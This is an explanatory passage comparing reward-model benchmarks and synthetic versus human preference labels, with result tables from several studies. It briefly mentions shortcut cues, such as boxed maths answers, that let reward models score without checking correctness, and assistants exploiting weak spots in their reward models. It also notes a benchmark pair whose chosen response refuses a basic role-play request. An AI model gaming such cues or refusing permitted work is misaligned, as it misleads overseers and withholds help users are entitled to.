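Chat Hard could help reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 scored some of its pairs. Lambert and colleagues removed the pairs where GPT-4 had made a clear mistake. In one, the prompt asked the model to answer as Tony Stark and skip the introduction, but GPT-4 gave the higher score to a response that began by introducing itself as "Iron Man AI". Most of the 37 GPT-4-scored pairs they kept differ mainly in style, such as a short answer and a long one. For those, they kept GPT-4's choice if some reason supported it.

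Their results by subset allow a rough check. Starling-RM-34B learned from responses ranked by GPT-4, and UltraRM-13b learned partly from GPT-4's ratings. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Reward model | Pairs scored by GPT-4 | Ordinary pairs labelled by people | Rejected response answers a neighbouring instruction | Rejected response answers GPT-4's altered instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
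| Starling-RM-34B | 91.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| UltraRM-13b | 86.5 | 85.0 | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 86.5 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 67.6 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 |

Starling leads on the pairs that GPT-4 scored, but it does almost as well on the ordinary pairs that people labelled, so agreement with GPT-4 is probably a small part of its success. Even a ten-point gain on the 37 GPT-4-scored pairs would raise a Chat Hard score by only 0.8 points. Starling's main weakness is on the neighbouring instructions, where it prefers the wrong response more than two-thirds of the time.

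Overlap with constructed training pairs could matter more. In 226 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs, the rejected response answers a different but related instruction. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues built their synthetic training pairs in almost the same way, so their judge was trained on pairs similar to about half of this category. Without that similarity, it might well have fallen behind the HelpSteer2-trained judge on Chat Hard too, instead of matching it.

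In the maths pairs, the reference solutions put the final answer inside \boxed{}, while the rejected solutions put it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model that favours boxed answers can therefore pick the right response without checking the maths, which makes up half of the Reasoning score. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that formats in this category may contain such misleading patterns. Synthetic maths data with many boxed solutions among its chosen responses could teach this shortcut, whereas general chat data might not. But the reference solutions are also terse textbook answers, so a reward model trained on labels from a judge that favours long, step-by-step explanations could be at a disadvantage.

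Ahrabian and colleagues found some evidence that RewardBench's labels are reliable. They sampled 50 pairs from those that their ten best reward models most often got wrong, and had three doctoral students in language technology judge each one. The majority judgment matched RewardBench's label on 49 of the 50. If wrong labels were common, they should have been especially common in this sample. But with only 50 pairs, an error rate of up to about one in ten is still plausible.

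The labels appear sound, but a high Reasoning score may still overstate how well a reward model reasons. A correctly labelled solution can be easy to recognise by a clue such as its box. Sampling the pairs that strong models miss also tends to leave out pairs where a clue gave those models the answer.

### How later benchmarks redraw the categories

Another drawback of planted errors, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), is that they don't look like the mistakes language models make on their own, which are the ones a reward model encounters in use. The paper's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has separate parts for what people like and what is correct.

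The first part of PPE contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The second part uses five existing tests of general knowledge, science, maths, code and instruction-following. Frick and colleagues had a model answer each question 32 times and checked every answer automatically. They dropped most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, then paired right answers with wrong ones. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a reward model can't use authorship to identify the right one. The best reward model they tested chose the correct answer in 69% of these pairs on average. A baseline that scores answers by their verbosity chose correctly in only 31% of the code pairs.

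RM-Bench, from 2024, varies the style of responses independently of their correctness, so the wrong answer is sometimes the better presented one. RMB, from the same year, separates helpfulness from harmlessness and also tests whether a reward model can find the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues note that RMB uses prompts from real users, unlike RM-Bench, but that neither uses new prompts.

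For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished conversations between users and chatbots. Each of the 1,865 test items has four responses, and in most domains only one is right, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are two responses. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark, partly because they must pick the right response from four instead of two. A reward model that prefers the right response to each wrong one 90% of the time would prefer it to all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

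| What the pair tests | RewardBench | PPE | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad quality | Chat | Human votes | None |
| Matching the instruction | Chat Hard | Instruction-following | Focus, Precise Instruction Following |
| A policy boundary | Safety | None | Safety |
| Correctness | Reasoning (maths and code) | Knowledge, science, maths and code | Factuality, Math |

RewardBench 2 also has a domain called Ties, for questions with several good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones, which ordinary pairwise accuracy can't test.

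These changes make it risky to carry a conclusion about synthetic data from one benchmark to another. RewardBench 2 has no separate code domain and no equivalent of the easy Chat category, where synthetic data often performs about as well as human data. PPE has no safety category, and Frick and colleagues removed potentially harmful conversations from the human votes. A reward model trained on poor safety data could therefore still score well on PPE.

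RewardBench 2 also relies more on machine judgement than the original. For Factuality, two language models had to agree on whether each response was accurate. For Safety, GPT-4o judged the responses against written rubrics. These two domains contain 925 items, almost half the benchmark, but make up only a third of the final score because all six domains count equally. Reward models trained on labels from similar language models may have an advantage in these domains. This is less of a concern for Math, where Malik and colleagues started from the answer that most model responses agreed on, then checked every item by hand.

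### Do higher scores lead to better assistants?

Developers use these scores mainly to predict how a reward model will perform in use. To test this, Frick and colleagues took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another at a random rank became the rejected one. They trained each copy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models without knowing which was which.

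Among these top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse assistants. The best assistant reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. Four of the nine assistants scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large model that had led the RewardBench leaderboard.

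This result is a reason not to choose a reward model by its rank, but it doesn't show that RewardBench measures nothing useful. The nine reward models were all selected for their high scores, so the range is narrow and small quirks can reverse a correlation. The votes also measure what Arena users like. Frick and colleagues had removed unsafe prompts from the training data, so the experiment barely tested how well a reward model judges refusals. The two best assistants were trained with the Athene reward models, which some of the same researchers had built.

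PPE's own scores predicted the votes better, with a correlation of 0.77. That figure is probably too high, because Frick and colleagues compared many measures on the same nine assistants.

Malik and colleagues used a much wider range of reward models, 113 in all, to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests, including maths, code and factual questions. The models' average performance on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts performance in best-of-N sampling, where the task is much the same as in the benchmark.

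Benchmark scores tracked results less closely in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same assistant with 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced poor assistants, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different branch of the model family than the assistant, or because their training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. A gap of a few points between synthetic and human data may therefore have no effect on the final assistant, though it may be greatly affected by mismatches like these, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

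A reward model can also label new preference pairs, but a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good labels either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared possible annotators for a large synthetic dataset. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from the project that gave its annotators search engines and AI assistants, scored higher on RewardBench 2 than Qwen 3 235B, a general chat model acting as judge. But in early experiments, assistants trained on the Skywork model's labels were significantly worse, so Melikidze and colleagues used Qwen. They give no figures or explanation for the difference, so the result is a useful counterexample but weak evidence of a general pattern.

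Their main experiment shows that the best data for training an assistant can be poor data for training a reward model. One method always paired a response from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 with one from the 0.6-billion version and labelled the larger model's response as chosen. Training an assistant on these pairs with DPO gave the largest average improvement of the ten datasets, 13.7 points across four tests. A reward model trained on them improved by only 10 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 27.8 for one trained on randomly selected pairs labelled by a judge. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the pairs' lack of variety. A reward model can fit such pairs by learning to recognise the larger model's writing, which helps little when it compares responses from other models.

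Differences between categories may matter more than a reward model's average score. Frick and colleagues split the human votes by type of prompt, such as maths, coding or instruction-following, and found that a reward model's scores on its weakest types predicted the trained assistant's success better than its average did. They suggest that an assistant can exploit any area where its reward model judges badly. If the same is true of safety, a reward model that matches its rivals on Chat but judges refusals less well could still produce a worse assistant.

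## Measured differences in each category

After one round, the judge trained on constructed pairs scored about five points lower than the one trained on HelpSteer2 on both Safety and Reasoning. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues then ran more rounds, for a total of five with constructed pairs and four with HelpSteer2. By the end, the gap on Safety had closed, but most of the gap on Reasoning remained.

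### Two judges over several rounds

Both judges started from the same Llama model and learned from machine-written reasoning, so they are more closely matched than in most comparisons. The table gives accuracies in per cent. A positive gap means the judge trained on constructed pairs scored higher.

| Category | Constructed, round 1 | HelpSteer2, round 1 | Gap | Constructed, round 5 | HelpSteer2, round 4 | Gap |
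|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.5 | 96.9 | +0.6 ± 1.2 | 96.6 | 94.1 | +2.5 ± 1.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 70.0 | +0.6 ± 3.0 | 84.2 | 77.2 | +7.0 ± 2.6 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 88.8 | −4.6 ± 1.8 | 91.5 | 91.6 | −0.1 ± 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 81.6 | 86.7 | −5.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 | 85.1 | −4.1 ± 1.5 |

The figure after each ± is the standard error of the gap, which estimates how much the gap would vary if the benchmark contained a different sample of similar pairs. With p₁ and p₂ for the two accuracies and n for the number of pairs in the category, it is

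standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For Safety in the first round, the standard error of the difference is √(0.842 × 0.158/740 + 0.888 × 0.112/740) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. Reasoning needs an adjustment because each maths pair counts more than each code pair. If a judge is equally accurate on both, the 1,431 Reasoning pairs give a score about as precise as 1,230 equally weighted pairs would.

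A gap of more than two standard errors is unlikely to come from the choice of test pairs alone. The first-round gaps on Safety and Reasoning are that large, as are the final gaps on Chat Hard and Reasoning. The formula probably overstates the standard errors, because it is meant for judges tested on different pairs, but these judges were tested on the same pairs and probably got many of the same ones wrong.

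The formula also leaves out chance differences between training runs, which may be just as large. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues report another first-round judge trained on constructed pairs, which scored 85.7 on Safety and 82.6 on Reasoning. With that judge, the gaps shrink to 3.1 and 4.1 points. When they mixed the two sources, a 5:1 ratio of synthetic to human data scored about three points higher in both categories than a 2:1 ratio. If human data raised these scores, the mix with more human data should have scored higher. A three-point gap from a single run is therefore weak evidence.

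The later rounds help here because each one trained the original Llama model afresh.

| Round | Safety, constructed | Safety, HelpSteer2 | Reasoning, constructed | Reasoning, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7 | 88.8 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| 4 | 90.5 | 91.6 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| 5 | 91.5 | – | 81.0 | – |

On Reasoning, the HelpSteer2 judges averaged 86.3 and the judges trained on constructed pairs averaged 82.3. The worst HelpSteer2 judge (85.1) scored higher than the best judge trained on constructed pairs (83.9), so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the gap. On Safety, the gap shrank in every round and was 1.1 points after four rounds each, less than its standard error. The near-perfect tie in the first table depends partly on giving the judges trained on constructed pairs an extra round.

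More rounds didn't improve Reasoning for either judge. The judge trained on HelpSteer2 had learned what that dataset taught about reasoning in the first round, and the judge trained on constructed pairs didn't learn it in later rounds. The amount of data is unlikely to explain HelpSteer2's advantage, since it has only about 10,000 training pairs and the synthetic set started from 20,582 prompts. Human expertise in programming is also an unlikely explanation, because HelpSteer2 excludes most code, which makes up half of the Reasoning score. A more plausible explanation is that HelpSteer2's labels give the most weight to correctness, whereas the label of a constructed pair records which response addresses the user's request.

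### What the tie on Chat is worth

Before this training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 97.6 on Chat, 58.9 on Chat Hard, 69.2 on Safety and 78.5 on Reasoning. Both kinds of data raised Safety by more than 22 points by the last round, but neither raised Chat. The two judges tied on Chat because the test is easy and left little room for improvement.

Benchmark errors could also affect small differences on Chat. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists 15 flagged Chat pairs, all from the subset whose labels depend on which model usually wins. In one of them, the chosen response refuses a basic role-play request. The flagged pairs make up 4.2% of the category, while the final Chat gap of 2.5 points equals only nine pairs. The label check by Ahrabian and colleagues is only mildly reassuring here because it drew on the whole benchmark, not just Chat.

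There is better evidence that constructed pairs teach something about ordinary answers. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues found that five rounds of training on such pairs raised the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer2's human-rated validation pairs from 65.5 to 71.0%. Its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8 to 78.9%. They don't report these results for the judge trained on human data, so the figures can't measure the gap between synthetic and human data.

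The overall RewardBench score is the average of the four categories. The constructed pairs were behind after one round of training, at 83.5 against 85.6, but ahead at the end, at 88.3 against 87.0. That final lead comes entirely from Chat Hard, where about half of the pairs resemble the constructed training pairs. The constructed pairs were behind on the average of the other three categories, and their deficit on Reasoning was four points.

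### Four datasets on small models

Shen, Sharma and Qin trained reward models on four datasets (UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and votes from Chatbot Arena) and compared them at several sizes. With Llama2-7B-chat as the starting model, UltraFeedback led on Chat, HH-RLHF on Reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on Safety.

GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, which led on Chat, and crowdworkers labelled HH-RLHF, which led on Reasoning. This fits the earlier pattern, but the Reasoning result is weak. Shen, Sharma and Qin say that most of their models did too poorly on Chat Hard and Reasoning for a proper comparison of the effects of label noise. They also note that Llama2-7B-chat had learned from part of HH-RLHF before the experiment. UltraFeedback's lead on Chat and PKU-SafeRLHF's lead on Safety recurred with the base version of the model and with smaller models, but they don't report the same for HH-RLHF's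 lead on Reasoning.

They also removed every example longer than 512 tokens. This kept the datasets comparable in one respect, but it probably removed many of the longer worked solutions and programs in UltraFeedback, so results for the filtered dataset may not hold for the full one.

The Safety result is much more robust. Ten thousand pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, so the lead doesn't come from having more data. Whether it favours human labels depends on who labelled PKU-SafeRLHF, which changed between versions.

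*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of more than 28 annotators who worked with an AI system, which *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) identifies as GPT-4. But the project's release notes, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, list joint annotation among the changes from an earlier beta to version 1.0 in June 2024. Shen, Sharma and Qin used a set of 30,000 pairs that probably comes from the beta, so people may have chosen its labels without AI help.

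Even then, humans would have contributed mainly the labels. In version 1.0, two language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, and models from the Llama family wrote the responses. By design, the prompts cover 19 kinds of harm, from privacy violations to animal abuse. A dataset of such prompts could well lead on Safety whoever labelled it, so its success is weak evidence that human labels are better than synthetic ones.

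### Results that point the other way

Wang, Dong and colleagues compared their HelpSteer2 reward models with others on the RewardBench leaderboard. They also trained Llama 3 70B on three older human-labelled datasets: HH-RLHF, the original HelpSteer, and Open Assistant, in which people wrote and ranked the responses. They list the models in the first four rows below as trained with GPT-4-generated data.

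| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| RLHFlow, Llama 3 8B | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 87.1 |
| Eurus, Mistral 7B | 98.0 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 82.8 |
| Starling, Yi 34B | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, Open Assistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 79.1 |
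| Llama 3 70B, HH-RLHF | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 66.1 |

ArmoRM is about a ninth of the size of the HelpSteer2 model, yet it scores 6.6 points higher on Reasoning, a difference of nearly seven standard errors. RLHFlow also scores higher than the HelpSteer2 model on Reasoning. On Safety, ArmoRM is 0.6 points behind. Reward models trained on synthetic data can therefore do very well on Reasoning, where constructed pairs fell short, and need not fail on Safety.

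These differences don't show that GPT-4's labels are better than human ones, because Wang, Dong and colleagues grouped the models mainly by whether the licences on their data allow commercial use. Their heading doesn't indicate how much of ArmoRM's data came from GPT-4 or which parts GPT-4 produced. A dataset with GPT-4's prompts and human labels could fall under the same heading as one labelled entirely by GPT-4.

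The Reasoning score may also overstate ArmoRM's ability. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested it on six other benchmarks, where it scored between 59.7 and 69.2. On PPE's correctness test, it chose the right answer 60.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their own smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 5.2 points lower than ArmoRM on RewardBench but 7.7 points higher on PPE's correctness test. Models trained on human labels can also show such a drop. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which learned from human comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses, scored 93.9 on RewardBench but only 63.2 on PPE's correctness test.

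The four models in the lower half of the table all started from Llama 3 70B, and each was trained on a different human-labelled dataset. Their overall scores range from 66.1 to 88.8, a spread more than ten times the overall difference between constructed pairs and HelpSteer2 after one round. Whether synthetic data "matches human data" therefore depends heavily on which human dataset it is compared with. A synthetic dataset that falls short of HelpSteer2 could still be far better than HH-RLHF.

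The spread among the four human-labelled datasets also differs by category. It is 3.1 points on Chat, 25.7 on Chat Hard, 36.0 on Safety and 35.8 on Reasoning. One might therefore expect almost any two preference datasets, even two with human labels, to give similar results on Chat and very different results in the other categories. The pattern that seemed to distinguish synthetic from human data is partly due to the test.

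### What else changes besides the labels

None of these comparisons changes only the labeller.

| Comparison | Prompts and responses | Starting model | Training method | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed pairs and HelpSteer2, by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues | Differ | Same | Same | About twice as many synthetic prompts before filtering |
| Four datasets, by Shen, Sharma and Qin | Differ | Same | Same | Compared at several sizes |
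| ArmoRM and HelpSteer2, by Wang, Dong and colleagues | Differ | 8B and 70B | Details differ | Differs |
| HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, by Wang, Dong and colleagues | Differ | Same | Choices in one, ratings in the other | More than ten times as many pairs in HH-RLHF |

The amount of data is probably the least important of these. HelpSteer2 and the small sample from PKU-SafeRLHF each beat a much larger dataset. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) show in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the training method matters much more. They collected comparisons, with written justifications, for the same prompts and responses that HelpSteer2's annotators had rated, then trained several kinds of reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

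| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that predicts five ratings | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Classifier, Bradley–Terry loss | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Classifier, Bradley–Terry loss with a margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Judge that gives only a verdict | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Judge that writes a justification first | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |

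Reasoning scores differ by as much as 13 points among models trained on human annotations from the same project. ArmoRM is a classifier, while the model trained on constructed pairs is a judge that writes out its reasoning, and such judges score lower on Reasoning even when trained on human data. The 16-point difference between ArmoRM and the final judge trained on constructed pairs therefore can't measure the quality of their data, which removes much of the apparent conflict between the two earlier results.

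A change in the loss alone can imitate a category gap. The version with a margin uses the annotators' opinion of how much better the chosen response is:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". For a "much better" pair, the chosen response's reward must exceed the rejected response's by 3 for the loss to fall to 0.69, which is the ordinary loss when the two rewards are equal. Adding the margin raised Safety by 4.1 points and lowered Reasoning by 3.1. If two teams had each used one of these losses on a different dataset, they might have concluded that one dataset was better for safety and the other for reasoning.

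Changing the starting model has effects of a similar size. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a classifier to predict HelpSteer2's five ratings from the base version of Llama 3 70B, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did the same with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The Instruct-based classifier scored 4.4 points higher on Reasoning and 5.2 higher on Chat Hard, but only 1.2 higher on Safety. Both classifiers were trained on the same human ratings, though with different learning rates.

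Leaderboards make this problem worse, because many entries use the same few models and datasets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench either shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. Counting the top entries that use synthetic data would therefore count some of the same evidence several times.

Differences in training method and starting model do not confound the comparison between constructed pairs and HelpSteer2, so its Reasoning gap is more credible than any gap taken from a leaderboard. But the two datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, and the prompts alone may have large effects.

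### Changing only the labeller

The relabelling experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels, because people and PaLM 2 Large labelled the same pairs. The researchers measured how often each reward model agreed with human labels it had not seen in training.

| Task | Human labels | Machine labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3 | 74.2 | −5.1 |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0 | 67.8 | −8.2 |
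| Harmless dialogue | 72.1 | 69.7 | −2.4 |

This is nearly the opposite of the RewardBench pattern. Machine labels did worst on helpful conversation and came closest to human labels on harmlessness. The harmlessness gap may even be due to chance. Lee and colleagues held out only about 2,000 pairs per dialogue task and split them between validation and testing, so the gap's standard error is at least 1.7 points.

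The test favours human labels, however, because the same pool of annotators labelled both the training and test pairs. A reward model can gain accuracy by learning that pool's habits, including its mistakes, but those habits help much less on RewardBench.

Lee and colleagues used reward models trained on machine or human labels to train assistants by reinforcement learning, then had people judge the responses. On helpful dialogue, people preferred the assistant trained with machine labels to the starting assistant 63% of the time, and the one trained with human labels 64% of the time. On harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of responses harmless for the assistant trained with machine labels, compared with 76% for the one trained with human labels and 64% for the starting assistant. This suggests that machine labels had a substantial advantage for harmlessness, even though the reward model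 trained on them agreed less with the human test labels.

For summaries, the size of the gap also depends on the judge model and its prompt. With a basic question as the prompt, the reward model's accuracy was 77.9%, 1.4 points below the human-trained model. Accuracy was 74.2% with detailed instructions and reasoning, and 66.4% with the smallest version of PaLM 2 as the judge. But the labels from detailed instructions led to a better summariser after reinforcement learning than those from the basic question, so a smaller accuracy gap doesn't guarantee more useful labels.

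*AIR* isolates the parts of a preference pair in a similar way. Its labellers are Llama and Qwen models, so it can show whether one model's labels are better than another's, but not how they compare with human labels.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) includes a more recent test with human labels. GPT-4o labelled pairs from HH-RLHF and from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers then trained assistants with DPO on either GPT-4o's labels or the human ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the assistants' responses with the starting model's. The figures are win rates in per cent.

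| Labels | HH-RLHF dialogue | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 56.4 |
| Human | 55.7 | 60.2 |

On summaries, GPT-4o's labels were almost as useful as human ones. On dialogue, training an assistant on GPT-4o's labels gave no improvement over the starting model, while training on human labels gave a clear one. Xu and colleagues report a single figure for dialogue, so the shortfall could be in helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Judge bias towards machine labels is unlikely to explain it, since the judge was a language model and still rated the assistant trained on human labels higher.

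The human labels in this test may have been unusually consistent. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels with selected human corrections, and it agreed with 91.8% of the human test labels on HH-RLHF. Lee and colleagues' models, trained on human labels, reached only 76.0% on the helpful part of that dataset and 72.1% on the harmless part. A stronger starting model could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. If the test labels were easier to predict than the annotators' original choices, the training labels may have been too, and the result would then apply more to carefully cleaned human labels than to ordinary ones.

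These tests rule out differences in prompts and responses as an explanation, but they cover only summaries and general dialogue. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues had people and machines label the same maths or code pairs. The evidence for the most persistent gap, on Reasoning, therefore comes from comparisons in which the prompts and responses also differed.

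## How the choice of prompts decides what a reward model learns

A dataset about recipes and travel plans can't teach a reward model much about requests for bomb-making instructions, even if every label is right. The Bradley–Terry loss is an average over the training pairs, so a kind of prompt that never occurs contributes nothing to it. This is easiest to see if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. Let one feature, f, be 1 when a response refuses a dangerous request and 0 otherwise. Each training pair then changes the weight of f in proportion to

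(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)) × (f_chosen − f_rejected)

No response about recipes refuses a dangerous request, so the second factor is 0 for every pair and the weight never changes. A real reward model's features are not separated this neatly, and the model it starts from already has tendencies. What it learns from one kind of prompt can carry over to another, and only experiments can show how much.

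Developers report the number of pairs in a dataset more often than any other property, but many pairs can come from few prompts. *PERSONA* (2024), a dataset of simulated people's preferences, has 158,600 training pairs but only 3,000 training prompts, or about 53 pairs per prompt. This repetition is useful for studying how different people judge the same request, but it doesn't add topics.

Topical spread is the range of subjects that the prompts cover. Difficulty matters separately, because a pair produces a gradient of only 0.01 on each score when the reward model already assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct ranking. Even a large, varied and difficult dataset can contain few prompts that match a particular test category.

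### One judge, four sources of prompts

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues tested the effect of prompt source by training Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge separately on each of four sets of prompts. Two sets came from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The figures are RewardBench accuracies in per cent.

| Prompts | Basis of the labels | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
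| None (before training) | – | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness, HH-RLHF | People's choices | 97.2 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| School maths, GSM8K | Known answers | 96.1 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Coding, WildChat | How the pair was built | 96.6 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Reasoning, WildChat | How the pair was built | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

The harmlessness prompts gave the best Safety score, 87.0, and the maths prompts gave the best Reasoning score. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues conclude that each source generally improves scores in related categories. People labelled the harmlessness pairs, so the Safety score is evidence about the effect of including safety prompts, not about how well machines label them.

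The Safety result is weaker evidence about coverage than it looks, because most of the improvement didn't require safety prompts. Every source of prompts raised Safety by at least 10 points, including school maths, and the coding prompts came within 1.7 points of the harmlessness prompts, a gap of less than one standard error. Training on comparisons between two responses probably helped regardless of the subject.

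Coding prompts raised the Reasoning score by only 1.2 points, although code makes up half of it. In the coding pairs, the rejected response answers an altered request, while the rejected programs in RewardBench contain a bug. Prompts on the tested subject may help little if the paired responses don't differ in the way the benchmark tests.

The Chat Hard scores are the clearest evidence that prompts matter. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues took both sets of prompts from WildChat and apparently built the pairs in the same way. Yet the judge trained on reasoning prompts scored 14.7 points higher than the one trained on coding prompts, a difference of more than four standard errors. Training on pairs that resemble those in Chat Hard is evidently not enough to raise the score when all the prompts are about code.

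The name of the reasoning set is also misleading. The model that sorted the WildChat prompts had 15 categories to choose from, including separate ones for "Coding", "Mathematical reasoning" and "Knowledge and Reasoning". The reasoning prompts therefore probably included almost no code and perhaps little maths, the two subjects that RewardBench tests under Reasoning. This could explain part of the constructed pairs' deficit in that category, but it can't easily explain all of it, because HelpSteer2 leaves out most code too.

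*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes EvalPlanner, a later judge that writes a plan for comparing two responses and then carries it out. Its training data combined 17,588 of the constructed WildChat pairs with 4,141 answer-checked pairs from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The version trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, without human preference labels, scored 89.4 on Chat Hard, 93.0 on Safety and 95.5 on Reasoning.

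In a smaller experiment, the same starting model was trained on only 2,500 MATH prompts. Its Reasoning score rose from 86.0 to 93.4, Chat Hard from 70.2 to 79.8, and Safety from 82.8 to 90.1, so training on maths evidently also helped with trick questions and refusals. Part of the gain came from the training method, since a version trained to give only a verdict scored 86.2 overall, compared with 90.5 for the version also trained to plan and reason.

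### Size and composition

If coverage matters more than quantity, adding more pairs of the same kind should soon stop helping. Shen, Sharma and Qin tested this by training reward models on larger and larger samples of their four datasets. Accuracy on unseen pairs from the same dataset usually improved, most of all for PKU-SafeRLHF, where it rose by 2.4 to 4.7% each time the sample doubled. But for most datasets, larger samples did not improve scores in most RewardBench categories, and some lowered them.

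That contrast fits the idea that adding pairs mainly improves how a reward model scores the prompts already in its training data. This idea would also explain why PKU-SafeRLHF outperformed a sample of HH-RLHF 14 times as large. Shen, Sharma and Qin don't name the category for that comparison, but it is almost certainly Safety, where PKU-SafeRLHF leads at every sample size.

PKU-SafeRLHF also seems to contain little repetition. Reward models needed at least half of the dataset to reach 95% of their final accuracy on its own test pairs. That is a larger share than they needed for any of the other datasets, including the Chatbot Arena votes, which are about as numerous. With HH-RLHF, 10 to 25% was enough. Shen, Sharma and Qin recommend that creators of preference datasets report how much the full set improves on a sample of 10 to 25%.

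Their largest starting models had 7 billion parameters. They cite the Llama 2 developers' report that accuracy was still rising after 2.9 million examples. Adding pairs to a very large collection can keep helping if the new pairs also include new kinds of prompt.

The EvalPlanner results support the same conclusion. A judge trained on 2,500 MATH prompts scored 90.5 overall, and one trained on 2,500 MATH and 2,500 WildChat prompts scored 92.3. Adding 17,000 pairs from the same two sources raised the score only to 92.5 when all the data was used in one round of training. Splitting the 22,000 pairs into two rounds, with new reasoning from the improved judge in the second, raised it to 93.9. The difference between the 1.8-point gain from adding WildChat and the 0.2-point gain from adding more pairs may be exaggerated, because scores are harder to raise near the top of a benchmark.

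The mix of prompts also matters for training assistants. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open preference datasets by training assistants on them with DPO, and used a language model to sort the prompts by task. Requests for information made up 49% of UltraFeedback and 51% of HelpSteer, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2 to 6% of any dataset.

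One of the five datasets contains only code. Training Llama 3.1 8B on it raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, the best result of the five. It also lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Qwen 2.5 7B improved at programming without a similar loss, so the loss from training on a narrow dataset depends on the starting model.

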